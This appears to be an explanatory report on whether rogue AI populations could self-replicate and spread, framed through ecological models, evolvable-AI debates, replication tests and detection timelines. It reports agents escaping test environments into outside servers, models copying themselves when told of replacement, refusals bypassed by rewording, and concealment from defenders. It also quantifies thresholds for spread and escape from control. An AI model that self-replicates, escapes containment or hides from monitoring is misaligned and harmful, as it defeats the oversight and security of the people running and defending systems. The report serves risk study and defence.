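The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, more than one in five attempts must succeed for the population to grow. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of units, because additions and losses are both proportional to it. Independent agents therefore have no critical population size. If they increase at all, they increase exponentially from the start, and their only lag is an inherent one.

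### How collaboration creates a threshold

In the second version of the model, all N units work on one shared attempt per interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ units for every unit already present:

τ·dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

If p(N) rises with N, a small group can shrink while a large group of identical agents grows.

To obtain a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further level of the tree solves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far. Each level also takes several times as much work as the one before. If N agents divide the search without duplicating effort, they do N times the work of one agent, so the depth they reach increases only with the logarithm of N. The result is

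p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of tested size N_ref, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra agents help. Doubling the group multiplies its failure rate by 2^(−β). Growth and loss balance when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref·[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents, and the largest group succeeds in 10% of attempts. With μ/κ at 0.20, the group would need a 20% success rate to maintain its numbers, so it shrinks. With β at 0.035, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents lowers the failure rate only from 90% to 87.8%. But the gains accumulate over repeated doublings, and the success rate reaches 20% at 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The laboratory would have found no growth in any group it tested, although 500 of the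 same agents could multiply.

The exponent 1/β is about 29 in this example, so small changes in the inputs change the threshold a lot. Crawley and Tanaka give the first figure in the table and the last three, and the others follow from their formula.

| Change to the example | Population needed for growth |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
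| μ/κ is 0.15 instead of 0.20 | 82 |
| μ/κ is 0.25 instead of 0.20 | about 2,900 |
| Useful work grows as N^0.72 because agents duplicate effort | 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off as a shared channel fills up | 550 |
| Useful work peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls | between 761 and 2,610 |

In the version with a full channel, no population of any size can grow if β is below about 0.026.

### What nobody has measured

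No one seems to have published measurements of p(N) for the task of adding agents. The nearest figures Crawley and Tanaka found for groups of agents on a cybersecurity task come from OpenAI, which tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of 1, 4 and 16. On a test of writing working attacks for known software flaws, fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents were set to do. In the example, that range alone would put the threshold anywhere between 88 and about 1,800. On a test of difficult web searches, β was higher, from 0.11 to 0.33.

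Each of these fits uses three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka treat them only as a check that the formula isn't obviously wrong. Groups of up to 16 are also too small to distinguish between versions of the model. If work levels off on a scale of 1,500 agents, the work done by a group of 16 is still within 1% of what the simple version predicts. Crawley and Tanaka also cite a study by Zhan and colleagues in which success at reproducing software rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. That study covers the right range of group sizes, but reproducing software is a different task from breaking into a computer and setting up a working agent there.

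### Assumptions behind the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a success adds units in proportion to the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a shared gate, such as a flaw in a widely used service, that every unit can use after a success to set up others in parallel. A stolen account with a fixed budget would instead add the same number of units however large the group was. If that number were 100, with μ at 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, a group of 16 would grow on average and then level off at about 73, because losses keep rising with N while additions barely increase. There would be no threshold, and the agents would persist in small numbers, like a sleeper population.

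Losses may also rise as a group grows, since more agents leave more traces. Crawley and Tanaka say that μ could depend on N but keep it constant. In their example, p(N) increases only from 0.20 at 463 units to 0.28 at 10,000, so the population would stop growing if defenders raised μ by about 40% over that range. Growth would also stop if κ fell because the easiest computers to break into had already been taken. Any real population would eventually run short of computing power, so the model's unlimited growth can describe only the early stages.

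Chance also matters, because the equation tracks the average population and all the units depend on the same attempt. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the population grows by 80% if the attempt succeeds and shrinks by 20% if it fails. At 463 units, the average change is zero, but the population shrinks four times in five. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which gives a loss of about 6% per interval at this size. The group would need about 7,800 units for long-run growth to reach zero. A smaller group could still take off after a few early successes, so one group dying out would be weak evidence about the next group of the same size. If κ and μ were both much smaller but had the same ratio, the thresholds for zero average growth and zero long-run growth would be nearly the same.

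### How a takeoff could be delayed

In the basic model, a small group shrinks rather than persisting at low numbers. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a group of 16 loses half its units in about six intervals. A rogue population below the threshold would be closer to a series of failed introductions than to a sleeper population like the water fleas of Lake Mendota.

A long delay would then have to come from later groups differing from earlier ones. If the largest group a developer runs has 50 agents and doubles every year, it passes the threshold of 463 in the fourth year, even if the agents never improve. Better models have the same effect by lowering the threshold. In the example, a group of 200 would shrink at first, but it would grow once the success rate of 16 agents had risen from 10% to about 13%. In both cases, earlier failures would not have shown that the next group would succeed.

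A single population can show a lag only if it happens to start just above the threshold, as in animals with a strong Allee effect. With the same κ and μ, a population of 500 units takes 83 intervals to reach 1,000, another 51 to reach 10,000 and another 21 to reach 100,000. How much warning that gives depends on τ, for which Crawley and Tanaka propose no value. The first doubling takes three and a half days if an attempt takes an hour, and more than a year and a half if an attempt takes a week.

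Counting agents would therefore give little notice, and a measure that changes before the numbers do would help. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three of them from models of populations and ecosystems. Crawley and Tanaka's equations also imply that an increase in how long failing groups last could be an early sign of a delayed takeoff. When 16 agents succeed 5% of the time, a group of 200 loses half its units in about 9 intervals. The same loss takes 21 intervals at a success rate of 10% and 53 at 12%, which is just below the rate at which such a group begins to grow. Someone would have to observe the failures closely to notice this, which is easier in a test environment than on other people's computers.

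### Testing larger populations step by step

Crawley and Tanaka propose that AI developers run such tests. In what they call ecological red teaming, a developer would measure how a group's success at hacking or copying itself changes with the number of agents. It would also estimate how many units the captured resources could support and how fast defenders would shut them down. In population pacing, the developer would gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, estimate N_crit along the way, and keep deployments below it. Better models lower N_crit, so the developer would have to repeat the work for each new generation.

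Crawley and Tanaka justify the proposal by the gap between the group sizes tested and those in use. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. The gap is real, but may be smaller than 10,000 against 16. By their own definition, agents under one controller can count as a single unit, so 10,000 coordinated agents could count as far fewer units.

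The estimates would also be rough. Suppose a developer runs 100 attempts with 16 agents and 10 succeed. The true success rate could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17.4%, which puts the threshold between 40 and almost 1,900 even if β and μ/κ are known exactly. Testing larger groups helps more than repeating the small tests because it requires less extrapolation. But κ and μ depend on defences outside the laboratory, which a sealed test environment can't measure. Records of how long malware survives on hacked computers might give a first guess at μ.

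For these reasons, a developer whose best estimate of the threshold was 463 agents could not assume that running 400 was safe. The tests would be more useful for showing whether success rises with group size at all, and for identifying group sizes for which there is no data.

### Agents that can evolve

Crawley and Tanaka keep the mix of units fixed as the population grows, so their agents cannot adapt. In a Perspective published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels considered what would happen if AI systems could adapt. They use the term evolvable AI for systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires copying, inherited differences between copies, and differences in how many further copies each one leaves.

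Some researchers distinguish two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy and what counts as success, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best becomes common. They cite Tierra, an experiment in which small programs competed for computer memory and processing time. Parasites that exploited the other programs evolved without anyone designing them.

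The main warning about control in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, drawn from antibiotic resistance, is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape the control. Suppose defenders remove 99% of ordinary agents in each round of shutdowns but only half of a rare resistant variant, and each survivor copies itself once before the next round. After three rounds, a million ordinary agents fall to 8, while 100 resistant agents remain at 100. Further rounds would still leave 100 resistant agents.

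This argument holds only if agents have inherited differences that affect their survival. Selection cannot act on identical copies of one model with the same instructions, although their stored notes, tools or instructions could diverge. Selection would also favour agents that monitoring misses, so a fall in detections could mean either that few agents are left or that the remaining ones are well hidden.

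In Crawley and Tanaka's model, resistance would appear as a smaller μ. Lowering μ/κ from 0.20 to 0.15 cuts the threshold from 463 to 82, so a population that survived long enough to adapt could become much harder to eliminate. But an Allee effect gives defenders an advantage that the antibiotic comparison leaves out. Pest managers don't have to kill every gypsy moth in a sparse colony, because a few survivors cannot recover. A hundred resistant agents might likewise be too few to keep adding units. Control that missed some agents could be enough if it worked quickly and the resistant variant had a high threshold.

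Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, also proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception.

### The dispute over how close this is

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that evolution without human supervision would be dangerous but doubts that current AI is near it. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) describes the paper behind his view, which he wrote with Simon Friederich. They compare AI development to domestication. People choose which systems to develop further and can select for obedience, so competition between AI companies need not produce selfish systems.

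Müller and colleagues objected that nobody controls this process centrally, because anyone can copy and modify a downloadable model. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is still breeding when many people do it, and that thousands of people with varied aims produced the different kinds of dog. He makes a similar point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Its agents produce offspring largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

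The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. One side argues that farm animals never became better at outwitting farmers because farmers bred them for milk or wool, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. Chess programs show that skill alone does not make a program try to escape, but they can only choose moves, so the example is weak evidence about agents that can write code and rent servers.

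Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can fail, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this risk in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. The scale is different with AI agents, however. A thousand test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 30 failing agents among 10,000.

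Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape human supervision eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest between these systems and defenders, as with computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. Introduced species are a less comforting comparison, since some, like the cats on Macquarie Island, have wiped out native prey.

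Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, as Crooks does for introduced species. Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause harm, and blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that gave up nuclear power. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

His argument from domestication also has limited force against Crawley and Tanaka's model, which requires neither evolution nor a drive to survive. In the model, the population grows if additions exceed losses, whatever the agents' reason for adding others. Reliable obedience would still prevent a takeoff, because the agents would never try to add others.

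Regulators can act on the difference between breeding and uncontrolled evolution only if they know when a system has crossed from one to the other. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest assessing whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, generate variation, undergo selection and reach outside resources such as cloud servers. They would require developers to record the ancestry of each variant and would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

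These checks do not depend on the number of agents, so an assessor would also have to ask about group size. A group could have all five properties and still be too small to grow, and a large enough group of identical copies could grow rapidly without any variation or selection.

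## What the absence of rogue AI spread shows

As of the start of December 2026, no public report seems to describe a rogue AI population that sustained itself outside a test. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have broken out of environments meant to contain them and into other people's systems. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal security test and into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sourbut considers full escape still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

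The closest known case to a rogue AI population is an agent that people launched. The security company Symantec found it in the summer of 2026 with a decoy, a server that imitates an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, attackers had designed the agent to run on other people's AI models, break into computers, use them to mine cryptocurrency and reinfect them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, describes it as recruiting other agents. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the captured instructions show what the attackers intended but not how many machines the agent took over or how long it lasted.

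There have also been false alarms. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the US homeland security secretary said a contact of his suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

### What contained tests have found

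In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test what an AI agent would need to do to replicate: obtain resources, copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), set up copies on other computers and keep them running. The researchers tested five leading models and judged that none was a credible threat at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

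AISI explained that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all may still fail to put them together.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have tried to copy themselves in other researchers' tests, mostly in situations likely to prompt it, such as when researchers told them they would be replaced.

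Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in May 2026. They told agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither could copy itself because their developer keeps their weights private, so both installed Qwen, a downloadable model. One of the smaller Qwen models copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In another experiment, a single instruction started a chain in which that model copied itself across four computers on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes.

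These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs and succeeded in 33% of the rest, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. Refusals offer limited protection, because Air and colleagues could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

The servers were also easy targets. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the researchers told the models to replicate and directed them to deliberately vulnerable systems. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each server had one planted weakness and none of the usual defences. They think the main obstacle for an agent outside a test would probably be finding vulnerable machines with enough computing power.

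### Anthropic's October report

Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, argued on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a replicator might not need powerful machines. They studied cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, could do many of the steps in self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, adds that these tests left out some security steps.

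Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, a Romanian news report, describes two other experiments that tested separate parts of the process. In one, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. In the other, a model directed a second model's spread through a virtual network, reaching all eight available machines in four of five trials.

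Copies also improved by reading notes earlier copies had left. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that one small model's success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. If notes helped as much outside a test, a population could begin to grow after a slow start without a new model, much as the flour beetles adapted to corn flour.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". Some news reports shortened this to a forecast of autonomous replication by the end of the year. The end-of-year forecast is about performance in simplified tests, so seeing no rogue AI spread by 31 December would neither confirm nor refute it.

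They expect such replicators to be slow, with a "doubling time of days", but hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic's view that slow replicators would be a "bellwether" for faster ones that could break into better-defended machines.

### What the sceptics dispute

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility was worth considering but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

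The more technical criticism is about whether the experiments showed replication at all. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This matters for the claim about shutdown, because if copies can spread only while a model on another computer directs them, switching off that computer stops the growth. By the definition that Crawley and Tanaka use, such copies might not count as separate members of a population.

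In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech, calls the self-replication framing "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers split the model across devices. Engadget also notes that the break-in they used was trivial. But Bailey does expect self-replicating models to appear. So does Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, though he would have guessed the summer of 2027. They disagree with Anthropic mostly about the date and how new the threat would be.

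John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised a stronger objection in September, before Anthropic's report. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he says the most capable current models need huge data centres and few other computers could host them. The Palisade and Anthropic tests address this objection only for smaller models. A population of copies of weak models on household devices may be possible well before a population of the strongest models, but it would be less able to get past defences.

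Splitting a model across many devices could also make each copy fragile. Suppose a copy needs all 15 of its devices, and each device has a 1% chance per day of being unplugged. About 14% of copies would then stop working each day, and a population that would otherwise double every five days would slowly shrink. A design that tolerated lost devices would avoid this, but someone would have to show that it works on real devices, whose owners switch them off without warning.

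### Three explanations for the silence

The lack of reports of a self-sustaining population could mean that none exists, that one exists but nobody has recognized it, or that small ones start and die out. It doesn't show which of these is true, and is evidence mainly against a fourth possibility, a large population that has been growing for months.

If no population exists, the reason may be that hardly anyone has tried to start one. Agents in the tests replicated because researchers told them to, and AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. The quiet period could then end if someone, such as a criminal group, decided to release a replicator. As with the banksia and its fires, past counts could not predict such a release.

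An unseen population is most plausible if it is not growing, because one that doubles every few days cannot stay small for long. Agents running on a fixed stolen budget might stay at a few dozen for years. The water fleas of Lake Mendota suggest that regular sampling can miss a population for a long time if it stays below the detection limit.

Looking for hidden cases takes a lot of work even inside one company. After finding a security incident involving its own models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence about the records it covered, although a model may overlook behaviour that similar models conceal. But nobody can search the logs of everyone who has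 downloaded a model to run privately.

Small populations that keep failing would leave brief traces, such as a few hours of charges on a stolen account. The owner might cancel the account and record an ordinary theft, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no such failures are happening. Repeated failures would also be poor grounds for reassurance, since a larger group or a better model might exceed the critical population size.

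### How late a count would come

Suppose the "doubling time of days" means five days, and a population starts with 10 copies. It reaches 100,000 copies after log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, doublings, which take about 66 days. If people discover the population at 1,000 copies, 1% of that size, they have half that time left, about 33 days, because the population grows a hundredfold before discovery and must grow a hundredfold again to reach 100,000.

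The table shows how the warning depends on the doubling time. The 53-minute doubling time comes from a Palisade simulator. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that one model produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak machines, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

| Doubling time | From 10 to 100,000 copies | Time left if found at 1,000 | Time left if found at 10,000 |
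|---|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | 12 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 day | 13 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| 5 days | 66 days | 33 days | 17 days |
| 10 days | 133 days | 66 days | 33 days |

These times start when somebody identifies what they have found, which may be well after the first odd observation. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, but that OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on the 19th and then connected it to the attack. A population that doubles every five days grows by about half in three days.

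Other attacks have lasted longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications company for more than two weeks under loose human direction. Researchers found it during a routine search because the attacker had mistakenly left a folder of transcripts unprotected. The agent was not replicating, but a population doubling every five days would grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

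### When silence becomes informative

The faster a population grows, the sooner a lack of sightings becomes informative. If a rogue AI population would grow from 10 copies to 1,000 in 33 days, and people would notice 1,000 copies, then a month without sightings is evidence that no such population started growing more than a month ago. A plant species growing at a rate of 0.2 a year takes 23 years to go from 10 plants to 1,000, so a botanist would have to wait that long to learn as much.

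Copies also don't need mates, which removes one common reason that small animal populations stall. The Palisade chain started with one agent, and each copy carried everything it needed to continue. Agents that succeed only by working together would still need a minimum number to spread.

Detection could also be quick if the copies were on well-monitored machines. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If 10 copies sat in separate companies and each had the same chance of discovery every day, there would be a 97% chance that at least one company noticed within five days. But that company might see only a single break-in. Few people monitor a television box at all, and a botnet on household devices mostly gets noticed when it attacks someone else. Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras, became notorious in 2016 when it knocked many large websites offline.

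However, the record covers only the models that existed while it was accumulating. At the loss rate used earlier, agents that work independently multiply only if more than 20% of their attempts succeed. At the success rates from the Palisade tests, a population of agents like Opus 4 would shrink by 14% per interval, and one like Opus 4.6 would grow by 61%. Real success rates would be far lower, because the tests used planted weaknesses. But in this example, nine months of development raised the success rate past the threshold, and years without spread by the older model would have given no warning of that.

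A rogue AI population that needs a model not released until next year would certainly look quiet now. By the rule for quiet species, the absence of spread today therefore doesn't change its odds.

Escaped agents have also had few chances to establish themselves. There are five known cases, Anthropic's four incidents and the Hugging Face attack, and none led to a lasting population. Even if these were independent trials, zero out of five would be compatible with a chance of establishment as high as 45% per incident. The evidence is weaker than that, because the agents were working on security tests and were not trying to establish copies elsewhere.

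The absence of observed spread is even weaker evidence because rogue AIs could hide. Symantec's decoy captured a script meant to conceal a cryptocurrency miner and erase its logs, so attackers already build concealment into tools that agents use.

A year with no detected spread is thus reasonably good evidence against a fast-growing population of current models on machines that people watch, but poor evidence about small, stable populations, populations on household devices, or models not yet released.

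### Signs that would come before a count

The earliest warning would probably come from tests, if they became more realistic. The warning would be a test in which a small, downloadable model finds its own targets, gets past ordinary defences and leaves a copy that can repeat the process without help from a model elsewhere. No published test has shown all of this together. Such a result would not mean that a rogue population existed, but the earlier lack of sightings would no longer be reassuring. Tests that measure only whether a model can replicate would also miss a change in whether it tries, so developers need to look for unprompted attempts in their own logs, as Anthropic did.

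Outside the laboratory, decoys can catch agents while they are still looking for machines. Symantec's received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but presumably most had nothing to do with replication, so the total is a poor measure of it. It would be better to count the captured instruction sets for setting up more agents, and to check whether unrelated decoys receive the same ones. Unexplained use of stolen AI accounts could be another early sign. Air and colleagues also list large file transfers, network scanning and unusual activity on the processors that run models, but these are routine in legitimate AI work and would not be enough without other evidence.

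Failed outbreaks could give a more direct warning if investigators traced which copy made which. Let R be the average number of further working copies that each copy makes before it stops. As long as R is below 1, every outbreak dies out, and its average total size, including the first copy, is 1/(1 − R). If R rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the average outbreak would grow from 2 copies to 5 and then to 20, even though no population had lasted. Investigators would need records of many failures to see this growth, because individual outbreaks vary widely in size. They would get no such warning if one new model raised R straight from 0.5 to 2.

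For the same reason, slow replicators may not provide the early warning that Anthropic expects. They would do so only if they appeared before faster ones and somebody recognized them. Slow replicators would run on cheap devices that hardly anyone monitors, whereas fast ones would need powerful servers and a model good enough to break into them. A strong model could reach those servers before a weak one had spread to enough television boxes for anyone to notice.
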